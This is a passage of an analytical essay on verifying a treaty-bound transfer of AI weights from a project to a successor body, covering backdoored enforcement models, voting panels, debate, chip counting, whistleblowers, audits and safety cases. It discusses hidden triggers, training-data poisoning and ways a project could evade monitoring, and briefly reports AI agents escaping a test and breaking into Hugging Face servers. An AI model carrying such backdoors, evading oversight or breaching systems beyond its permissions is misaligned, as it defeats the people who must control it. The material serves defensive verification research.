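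The founders can also limit the damage from a wrong answer. If the model can only object, and its objections are limited to the two 14-day pauses in the earlier example, even a completely disloyal model can't stretch the transfer beyond 35 days. A false approval can't release the weights either, because the model holds no key shares. The founders would know both limits without testing the model, but they would still have to verify the program that enforces them.

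Changing what the model reads also helps. A model from another supplier could rewrite each report in plain language and round the numbers before the first model sees it, which would destroy a signature hidden in the last digits. The rewriter could also replace the names of the project and the successor body with "Party A" and "Party B". Neither step is a complete defence, because a disloyal model might still guess who Party A is. A careless rewriter might also leave out an important sentence, so people should compare the two versions.

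The founders could go further by limiting the enforcement model's input to a strict form. If the model reads only 20 boxes, each marked yes or no, it has 2^20 possible inputs, or 1,048,576. At one ruling per second, the founders could test every one in about 12 days. A million tests were useless against a 128-bit trigger, but here they cover essentially every input, as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same form. The form is also too small to hold a 512-bit signature.

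By then the founders would have a complete table of rulings, so they could put the table in the release program and leave out the model. Whoever fills in the boxes would then have to make the difficult judgement. This would still be progress, because the founders could give each box to different people or models and check each answer against the evidence.

### Five models and a shared weakness

Where the founders do need a model's judgement, they can ask several and follow the majority. Suppose that five models vote, and that each has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor that favours the project. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are compromised is:

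10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Now add a 5% chance that some common cause has compromised all five:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%

Most of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so adding more models hardly helps. Using seven models lowers the total only to about 5.3%, while keeping five and halving the chance of a common cause lowers it to 3.3%. The founders should also avoid letting a single model block the transfer, since the chance that at least one of the five is compromised, including through a common cause, is about 44%.

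A common cause is quite plausible. Developers train on much of the same public text, so someone who poisons that text can reach many models at once. Smaller developers often start from the same few open models, or train on answers from a leading company's model. Developers also buy chips from the same manufacturers, run the same software libraries and follow the same published methods. Models from five different companies could therefore have one origin. The verifier should trace each model's ancestry, data and suppliers before giving it a vote, just as it checks whether the key shares are under common control.

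The best way to reduce the risk is to have the recipients supply their own models. Agreement between the models is stronger evidence when the people who built them want different things. Shulman said in his 80,000 Hours interview that a conservative who distrusts vaccines might dismiss advice from a model that opponents built, but could hardly dismiss the same advice from an honest model that conservatives built. In the running example, Japan, Germany, South Korea, the project and a neutral country could each contribute a model.

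The recipients' three models would form a majority, so the project could again object that they might order the handover early. The founders could answer that objection by limiting the models to the narrow questions above and leaving the release to the key shares. The recipients' models will also be weaker than the project's, but they probably don't need to be the world's best to recognise an unfixed fault in a report.

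### Questioning a strong model with a weaker one

If some questions are still too hard for the recipients' models, the recipients could use a trusted weaker model to cross-examine the stronger one, as Shulman suggests. The weaker model can request the exact passage behind each claim, check the quotation, and request an explanation for any opposing evidence the stronger model left out.

The best-known experiments on this are from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues had two strong language models argue for different answers to questions about a story the judge hadn't read. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on a wider range of tasks. A debate between two strong models helped weak judges more than a single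 strong model defending an assigned answer. But when the judge could see all the material from the start, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

These results support cross-examination mainly where the strong model has read something the judge has not, such as a million pages of test records. They also suggest a strong opponent is better than a lone questioner. The recipients may not have a strong model to use as the opponent, and using a second copy of the project's model would be risky because a disloyal model could deliberately argue badly for the handover. In the experiments, both debaters tried to win. Today's models are also far more capable than those of 2024, and the gap between the project's model and the recipients' might be wider than any in the experiments.

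Cross-examination would catch a ruling that relies on an invented fact. It would be less effective against a model that picks a true but minor fault and exaggerates its importance. The cross-examiner can be compromised too. Kwon and colleagues cite a case in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that screens for harmful content. If cross-examination leaves a serious doubt, the founders should decide the point themselves.

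### The price of simple rules

Every restriction on the model makes the mechanism worse at handling events the drafters didn't foresee. Suppose the treaty requires certificates from three named laboratories, and one closes a year before handover day. A fixed rule would block the transfer forever. If a single state had taken control of the successor body, the rule would hand over the AI anyway, because nobody thought to add a condition against it. A capable model with wide discretion could recognise both problems.

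That discretion is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a panel of five models has a 5.8% chance of being compromised, and a compromised panel would be as bad as a serious failure of fixed rules. The panel is then better only if fixed rules would go seriously wrong in more than 5.8% of possible futures. This comparison favors the panel because it assumes that honest models always get the unforeseen cases right. Nobody can measure how often the rules would fail, but the founders can make a rough estimate by asking many people and AI models to invent awkward situations and applying the draft rules to each.

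For the running example, fixed rules with a human exception look better than a powerful judge, because the treaty has few conditions. The treaty could let any six of the nine founders replace a closed laboratory or suspend a transfer to a captured successor. That power needs a time limit and must be part of the formal claim, because six founders could also use it to keep control. The five allied founders would need one more vote to suspend the handover, but they could prevent the other four from replacing a laboratory. The treaty should therefore name substitutes for every laboratory in advance, so that an ordinary closure doesn't require a vote.

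## Looking for ways around the mechanism until handover day

The project could still have a working AI after the handover, even if the founders write simple rules, prove the release program correct, inspect the locks and transfer the official system on time. It might have kept a second copy of the weights, built an undeclared data centre, or handed over an old model after training a newer one that the treaty doesn't mention. Its guards might also refuse to let the successor body into the building. The project could arrange any of these after the verifier has approved the mechanism, so the search has to continue until handover day.

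### Counting chips instead of copies

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. Nobody can search every place such a drive could be hidden. Running the model is harder to hide. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them, and the project would probably use two servers with eight chips each.

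*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), recommends tracking computing capacity rather than electricity, data or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up too little space. A United Nations brief (2025) adds that AI developers will probably depend on computing even more as their systems become more capable.

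However, counting chips can detect only large-scale use. Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, and two servers are far below that. If the project's 10,000-chip data centre can run 625 copies of the model, a locked room with 160 chips can run ten. So counting chips can show that the project is unable to run the weights on a large scale, but not that it is unable to run them anywhere, which is the second part of the founders' claim. The treaty should state how many hidden chips the verifier could miss, and the founders should ask what the model could do with that many.

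Training a newer model usually takes far more chips than running a finished one, so counting chips is more useful for detecting training. But the treaty has to cover the new model, so it should apply to every large model the project trains before handover day and require the project to encrypt each one with the founders' key before using it.

The verifier can look for spare copies by listing everyone who has held the weights in usable form, starting with the contractor, and asking them to account for every backup, storage purchase and large data transfer. The founders can also limit how fast data leaves the building. At one kilobyte a second, or about 20 pages of text a minute, copying a terabyte would take 32 years. An enforcement model could work within that limit, but the main AI could not serve many users, so it would need an optical recording scheme like the one that Cankaya, Kryś and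 colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. None of these measures would stop someone from using a copy made before the limits began.

Physical control is simpler to check. The verifier should find out who commands the guards, who can cut the power and whose soldiers are nearby. If the project controls all three, the successor body could have all the right keys and still be locked out, unless the recipients have their own backup site.

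### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions, two about declared computing and two about undeclared computing:

1. Did the declared computers do the work that the project says they did?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared computers also do something else?
4. Does the project have other large groups of chips that it didn't declare?

Here too, a cheat will choose the weakest check. If the first three checks each have a 95% chance of catching a violation, but the fourth, for secret data centres, has only a 40% chance, a project that cheats will build a secret data centre, and the verifier's chance of catching it will be 40%.

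The paper then proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | What it might reveal in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | The chips sign records of the models, data and programs they run | Partly on sale, with a poor security record | A newer model on declared chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Early pilots; the strongest version needs new hardware | Training that the project presents as ordinary use |
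| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun some of the work to see whether it explains the total | Unsolved technical problems; wide margins of error | Chips doing more work than the project declared |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Ready to set up | A retained copy, or an order to hide one |
| Interviews | Verifiers ask staff about a short list of agreed topics | Ready to set up | Accounts that contradict each other |
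| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | A secret site, or a plan to keep control |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until there is much more research and testing. For example, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for isolating programs and securing a machine's start-up. Chip makers can't repair some hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

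Network taps avoid some of this because the founders can add them to existing machines. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that optical taps inside a data centre would add about 0.2–1.5% to its total cost. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA chips. But MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, warns in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) that taps must intercept all or almost all communication. Inspectors therefore have to check that the wiring doesn't let data bypass the taps, and guard it afterwards.

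The paper calls the six layers "largely independent", but they are probably less independent than that in a handover. A project involving only ten loyal engineers weakens whistleblowing, interviews and some intelligence work at the same time. Taps and meters also can't monitor chips they aren't attached to, so the technical layers need a separate way to find undeclared sites.

Inspectors can look for ways around the mechanism by following random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips already sold are harder to trace, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Inspectors can also check for hidden rooms by comparing a data centre with its plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. Satellites might find other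 sites by their heat. A secret project could build underground or underwater, but that would involve more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

The founders could check the project's list of chips against sales records. They would need help to do this from Taiwan, which is home to TSMC but is not a founder.

### What only staff can reveal

A meter might show that the project used too much electricity one night, but not who ordered the work or why. An engineer who was there could explain both. Staff could also reveal a copy on a disk in a safe, which a meter couldn't detect because it uses no electricity.

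Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed for three AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. With that many people, a secret is hard to keep. Suppose that everyone who knows about a retained copy has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in any year. With 50 people, the chance of at least one report within a year is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

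If only five people work on a secret project, the chance that a whistleblower exposes it is only about 10%. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a secret data centre, which takes many people to build, than the copying of a file, which may take one. They will also become less useful as AI takes over the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train the AI systems doing this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but the project would then have to hide the removal too.

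Staff should be shown what the project has declared, because they can't recognise a false statement they have never seen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends mandatory reports at regular intervals, which would give staff specific claims to check. The verifier should also meet every employee in person several times a year, so that nobody attracts attention by asking for a meeting. Each meeting can cover the same few questions, such as whether anyone has asked the employee to keep a copy of the weights or to avoid mentioning a machine.

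In the running example, many of these employees would be Americans working under secrecy laws, so the treaty should protect them from prosecution for a narrow report to the verifier. Another founder should offer them a home and an income if that protection fails. A report alone shouldn't be enough to condemn the project, since an employee might be mistaken or have a grudge, but a report that names a room, a date or an account gives inspectors something to check. If the project stops its staff from attending the meetings, the treaty should count that as a violation in itself.

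### Plan A and the trust it still needs

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed attempt to combine many of these methods. It describes what the organisation thinks governments should do, and is not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, and neither trusts the other to comply. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains the verification in three steps:

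1. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, through the few companies that design and make them.
2. They trace existing chips by locating large data centres and following sales records.
3. They move the chips to licensed sites, where each side can inspect the other's work and install monitoring equipment. This equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two sides could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have so little computing power for research.

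That is less reassuring for a handover, because a project that had kept a copy of the main AI could skip most of the research. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Just 1.5% of those, or 60,000 chips, would be enough to run 3,750 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The founders would therefore need to trace a larger share of the chips than Plan A does, or have much better evidence that nobody kept a copy.

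Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, defended its emphasis on openness in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If auditors came only once a month, he said, a company could tell itself that "we have a whole month before they come back". Plan A calls for publishing logs from research data centres as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments can all look for violations. He also discussed kill switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's new chips. Because the switches might contain a backdoor, Plan A has a cruder alternative, in which each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, such as Mongolia for the American ones and Canada for the Chinese ones.

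Critics object that all this still requires a great deal of trust. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that each side must trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. It must also trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. He adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet and the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

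Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is more sympathetic but raises a concern about speed. If detection takes several days, a cheat could copy its weights elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms, and its rival might hesitate to destroy data centres if that meant losing its own. One suggested remedy is to have reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. A hidden trigger in such an enforcement model could start an attack or prevent one.

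Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan gives the two countries no agreed way to settle disagreements short of destroying each other's computing. The AI Futures Project replied that openness and a mutual threat would still be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

Friedman is right that verification never removes the need for trust, but it can reduce how much the recipients have to trust the project itself. In the running example, they can send their own inspectors and build their own meters. The project writes its own declaration, but the recipients can compare it with records from factories, power companies and shippers, which would all have to be false in the same way to hide a false declaration. Forethought's worry about speed is harder to answer, because finding out that somebody has copied the weights doesn't undo the copying.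 The founders should therefore spend more on preventing copies than on detecting them quickly.

### Changes after approval

The verifier approves a particular set of programs, models and machines. If handover day is five years away, the project will have good reasons to replace some of them, and each replacement could introduce an override. The founders should agree on the rules before anyone needs a change:

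| Change | Who must approve | What the verifier checks again | If they withhold approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the release program | Six founders and the successor body | Every changed line, the proofs and an independent build | The old version stays |
| Urgent repair that only switches a function off | Any four founders, for 14 days, once | That nothing else changes | The function stays on, and the verifier warns every founder |
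| Replacement chip or lock | Inspectors from three founders, at least two of them outside the five-country bloc | Its identity, its seals and whether it came from the jointly guarded stock | The machine stays off, and a spare takes over |
| Renewal of a machine's certificate | Six founders | The seals, software version and location | The founders make the machine's rulings themselves |
| Retrained enforcement model | Six founders and the successor body | The data, the whole training run and all behavioural tests | The old model stays, or the founders answer its question themselves |
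| New version of the main AI | Six founders and the successor body | The encryption, and the account of every copy | The project may not use it |

Four founders can approve an urgent shutdown because any four can already block the handover. Like the treaty's pauses, the shutdown has a time limit.

A missing approval should never postpone handover day. Otherwise the project could delay the handover by letting a certificate lapse or by submitting an update that no careful verifier could accept. The rules also have to cover firmware, which the chip's manufacturer usually approves. Baker and colleagues think states may be able to transfer that approval power to a verifier by revoking the manufacturer's key.

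The founders might prefer to allow no changes, because any update could contain an override that the verifier misses. If each update has a 1% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one of 60 monthly updates does is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. With one update a year for five years, it is about 5%. But a system that nobody updates keeps every flaw discovered in it. If the founders had frozen a mechanism in November 2026 with only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, they would have had to reopen it after the news of 5 December.

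The best compromise is to freeze as little as possible. The short program that releases the weights should almost never change, while the founders can update the less critical software around it once or twice a year. In the last 90 days before the handover, they could allow only repairs to flaws that someone could use to stop or reverse the handover. A dishonest project might hold back a flaw until those 90 days, so the founders also need a manual procedure that doesn't depend on the project's machines. Six founders would use their key shares on computers at the recipients' site and start the main AI there.

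### Practising the handover

Both the manual and automatic procedures need practice. The founders can begin by transferring a small, harmless model, then an older version of the main AI. Next, the successor body could take over 1% of the data centre for a week while the project's staff try to get back in. This would test whether the project could reverse a handover, as well as whether it could block one. These exercises put little at risk for the project, but they could expose a forgotten administrator account or a door that only the project can open.

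Surprise inspections are better than regular ones because the project can't plan around them. If inspectors come on the first of every month, the project can run a secret ten-day job from the second to the eleventh with no chance of a visit. If they instead throw dice each morning and have a one in thirty chance of coming that day, the chance of at least one visit during the job is:

1 − (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 29%

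The number of visits is about the same, and the chance rises to 64% for a job lasting 30 days. But inspectors must be able to enter within hours, or the project will have time to stop the job and erase the evidence.

In the most useful rehearsal, the project's own engineers would be paid to try to stop the handover. They know the system better than the verifier does, including shortcuts that nobody wrote down. Several teams would compete, each with the source code and ordinary staff access, and some of the guards and electricians should take part too. The founders could secretly plant one override in the test system to check whether the teams are really trying. If ten separate attempts fail, the verifier can be 95% confident only that such attempts succeed less than about 26% of the time. The rehearsal also can't rule out that an engineer knows of an override and is keeping quiet.

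The prize therefore has to compete with whatever the project might offer for silence. Baker and colleagues found that technology companies rarely pay more than $100,000 even for the most serious hardware flaws. $50 million would be cheap for control of the world's most advanced AI. The founders should promise immunity to any engineer who helped build an override and reveals it, and should let that engineer claim the prize through the whistleblower programme.

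These exercises will also produce false alarms, which the founders should record. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement could quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating. By handover day, the verifier should know how often a meter fails or a harmless update changes a hash, and what each looks like. The prize should shrink as that day approaches, so an engineer who finds a real override has no reason to delay reporting it.

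## Weighing the results and deciding whether to accept

A matching build, 300 dismantled locks and a series of rehearsals are different kinds of evidence, so the recipients can't simply add them up. They need a single argument that connects each result to the founders' claim and shows where the evidence is weak.

### Putting the evidence into one argument

Aviation and nuclear power already use documents of this kind, called safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, describes them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI treats a full safety case for AI training as a long-term aim, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor.

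A safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence for each, the assumptions behind that evidence, and the gaps. In *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations*, OpenAI recommends that every test report state which claim the test was meant to support. This would stop the project from presenting a test of fairness, for example, as proof that the enforcement model has no trigger. In the running example, a short version might look like this:

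| Smaller claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release program follows the treaty | Proof, source review, independent builds | The specification describes what the recipients want | Faults in the chips that run it |
| The approved program is the one running | Attestation, jointly guarded machines | Nobody stole a signing key before joint custody began | Physical attacks between inspections |
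| The project can't open the encrypted weights alone | Record of the key ceremony | No six founders secretly act together | The five allied founders need only one more |
| The enforcement model can't delay the transfer beyond 35 days | Proof of the limit in the release program | The locks obey that program | None that depends on the model's loyalty |
| The locks stop obeying the project | Inspection of 300 out of 10,000 | The factory could not predict the sample | Up to about 100 locks with a bypass |
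| The project has no other usable copy | Storage records, interviews, chip counts | Everyone who held the weights early told the truth | A copy on a disk |

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues identified four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe: it could not cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it would not try to, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The same distinction is useful here. The 35-day limit doesn't depend on the enforcement model's loyalty. The last row is the weakest part of the argument because it depends mostly on people not having done something they could easily have done.

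A safety case can be badly wrong if its writers assume the conclusion. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer had left more than 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to its customer, and the independent adviser had approved the work without reading the reports. The founders could guard against this by having the project write the argument for acceptance and paying a separate team to write the best argument that an override exists. The recipients would read both arguments, with the unresolved gaps listed on the first page.

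### Three clean checks, three different answers

Suppose the recipients start with a 20% chance that the mechanism contains an override. They run three checks, which would catch an override 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and all three come back clean. These numbers are invented. If m is the chance that all three checks miss an override that exists, and an honest mechanism always passes, then the chance that one remains is:

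0.2 × m / (0.2 × m + 0.8)

The answer depends on how the checks' mistakes are related:

| Assumption | Chance that all three miss (m) | Chance that an override remains |
|---|---|---|
| The checks miss things independently | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% | 1.5% |
| The two weaker checks catch only what the strongest also catches | 30% | 7% |
| One override in ten is where no check looks, and the checks are otherwise independent | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 15.4% | 3.7% |

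Suppose the recipients think accepting an override would be 20 times as bad as the delay for a redesign that would remove it. They should then accept only if the chance of an override is below one in 20, or 5%. They would accept under the first and third assumptions but not under the second, although the test results are the same.

The verifier can plant overrides in test copies and record which checks catch each one. This would help show whether different checks miss the same overrides, which more precise catch rates would not. If the code reviewers and the auditing model keep missing the same ones, the recipients should count them as little more than one check.

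Planted overrides reveal less about places that nobody thought to check. If one override in ten is in such a place, even perfect checks everywhere else would leave a 2.4% chance of a hidden override. A dishonest project chooses the hiding place after studying the checks, so the true share could be much higher. If it were half, the 3.7% would become about 12%.

The starting figure of 20% is a judgement too. Someone who began at 50% would be left with 5.7% under the first assumption and would refuse to accept. The verifier should therefore publish the calculation so that each founder can enter its own numbers, rather than present one percentage as a measurement.

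### A separate rule for false alarms

The calculation assumes that an honest mechanism never sets off an alarm, but real ones will. If an honest mechanism would set off the three checks 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

Founders who treated every alarm as cheating would reject half of all honest mechanisms. If the verifier instead dismissed every alarm that had a plausible innocent explanation, and half of the real alarms had one, the catch rates would fall to 25%, 30% and 35%, and the chance of a remaining override after a "clean" result would rise from 1.5% to about 8%.

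Before testing begins, the founders should agree on a rule for closing an alarm, and the rule should also bind the recipients. One reasonable rule is that an alarm stays open until somebody finds the cause and a second team, working for a different founder, confirms that it is harmless. Failing to reproduce an alarm would not be enough to close it, since a hidden override might respond only once. If an alarm is still open on an agreed date, the founders replace the part concerned or use the manual procedure, so that an unexplained fault can't postpone handover day.

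### Access to the weights and the staff

The catch rates also depend on what the project lets the verifier see. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after the company's AI agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

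The agreed access is narrower than what was promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and must approve each person Transluce sends. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

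OpenAI ran these pilots voluntarily. In a handover, though, the project should not be able to refuse a request or reject an inspector by itself, because it could withdraw any access that the treaty leaves to its goodwill just when the verifier begins to find something. The founders could send disputes to a panel on which the project has no majority, with a decision due within days. If the panel upholds a request and the project still refuses, the verifier should treat the matter as an open alarm.

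The verifier also needs contacts inside the project who can answer freely, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether they can. The company dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

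The three fired employees give different accounts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the stated reason was accessing an executive's email, using permissions the company had granted for recruiting and had failed to remove when asked. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking to the press, and their joint letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI has since agreed to further assessments by METR, so the first of these has not happened.

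OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but a project might also use that power to remove an inconvenient contact. To deal with both possibilities, the treaty should require the project to give the verifier its reasons and evidence in writing before it removes anyone who has worked with the verifier. The verifier should also be free to interview that person afterwards, in addition to the treaty's protection for whistleblowers.

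### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please whoever hires it. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. In the experiment, some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

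American states have begun to regulate AI auditors, but they let companies choose their own. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain that Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other and that payment can't depend on the result. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could pass even if no one has searched its models for a secret loyalty.

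California took a different approach in September by setting criteria for organisations that verify AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 2029 only people on a state register may carry out the audits the law covers. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. A register keeps out some unqualified auditors, but a company can still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

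Auditors can have conflicts of interest other than payment. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI for its pilot apart from computing and equipment. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. An auditor that might later sell itself to the project it audits has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if its staff are honest.

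For the handover, the founders should pay several years' fees into a common fund before the work begins. The recipients would choose the verifiers, who could not work for the project or sell it a company for several years afterward. The project could still object to a verifier who had, say, worked for a rival's intelligence service, but the panel would rule on the objection.

### Findings that nobody may publish

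Outside evaluators used to have very little freedom to report what they found. METR's predecessor tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, the group asked people not to say that it had audited either model, partly because it had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

The November agreements are better. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the deal. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can say how any removals affected its conclusions.

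Three of the terms would cause serious trouble in a handover:

- **Unreleased models.** Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The enforcement model would probably be such a model until handover day, so the public would learn nothing about it.
- **Conversations with staff.** Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents the spread of rumours, but a project hiding a copy of the weights would hardly confirm an engineer's report of one.
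- **Time to make repairs.** In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. For an ordinary security flaw this protects users. Here, it could give the project time to destroy evidence.

The verifier should make sealed copies of the relevant files, then send every finding to the recipients and the project at the same time. The public version can wait until nobody can exploit the flaw. Technical secrets can go into an annex that only the founders' experts read. The Illinois law is weaker on this point. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit and keeps the full one.

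### A government that would have to investigate itself

Governments have the money, laboratories and legal powers to run these checks, but they have their own interests. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, argue that the US executive branch has good reason to search AI models for loyalties to China or to an AI company, but no reason to search for loyalties to itself. All the official bodies that could do this are in that branch, which can also pressure developers through contracts, export licences and antitrust cases. A company hoping for a contract might even build in a loyalty without being asked, by guessing what officials would like. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models that government uses, and independent researchers to start testing commercial models in the meantime.

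The argument about the incentive is right, though the remedy would work better for Americans than for the other founders. A congressional team might well expose a model that favoured the president, but it would have less reason to expose one that favoured the United States over Japan. Independent researchers cannot buy access to an enforcement model as they can to a commercial chatbot.

In the running example, a clean report from an American agency would be good evidence against a Chinese backdoor and weak evidence against an American one. Japan's agency would have the opposite bias, and might overlook a loyalty to Japan. The founders should therefore assign each search to someone who would gain from finding that override. All nine might overlook an override that helped them against the rest of the world, so at least one verifier should come from a country that has no share of the key.

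### How people who can't read code could believe the result

Most people whose future depends on the handover will never read a proof or inspect a chip. They are like voters, who rarely watch ballots being counted but can have good reasons to trust the count when observers from rival parties were present and none could point to fraud.

How much a clean report should reassure a layperson depends on who wrote it. Approval from a verifier that would approve the mechanism whatever it found changes nothing. But if a verifier would find and report an override 70% of the time, its approval cuts the odds of an override to 30% of what they were. A layperson can't measure that 70%, but can ask who pays the verifier, what it would gain by finding something, and how it did in blind tests. They can understand a test result such as "It found 12 of the 20 loyalties that another team had planted" without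 technical training.

Rivals also make false accusations, so the methods have to be public and the results repeatable. If the founders publish the source of the release program, a university in Brazil or India can build it and compare the hash with the official one. If Germany reports a hidden command, South Korea can try it. People can then see whether others got the same result, instead of having to decide which government is more honest. But outsiders can't repeat an interview or a search of a building, so for those checks they have to rely on the signatures of rivals who were present.

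The verifiers should also publish their disagreements, the requests the project refused, and the list of gaps. This will make the mechanism look less secure than a short statement of approval would. But if the public first hears of a gap from a critic two years later, it may stop believing the rest of their findings.

### Four possible decisions

The verifiers report the evidence to the recipients, who decide whether to accept. Since the successor body may not exist yet, the founders could decide for it, but the United States should not vote on whether to trust its own project. Acceptance could require the votes of six of the other eight founders. The four English-speaking allies of the United States would then need support from at least two of the remaining four.

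| Decision | When it makes sense | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | No alarm is open, and the remaining risk is tolerable even under the least favourable reasonable assumptions | The approval lapses after a year or after any unauthorised change |
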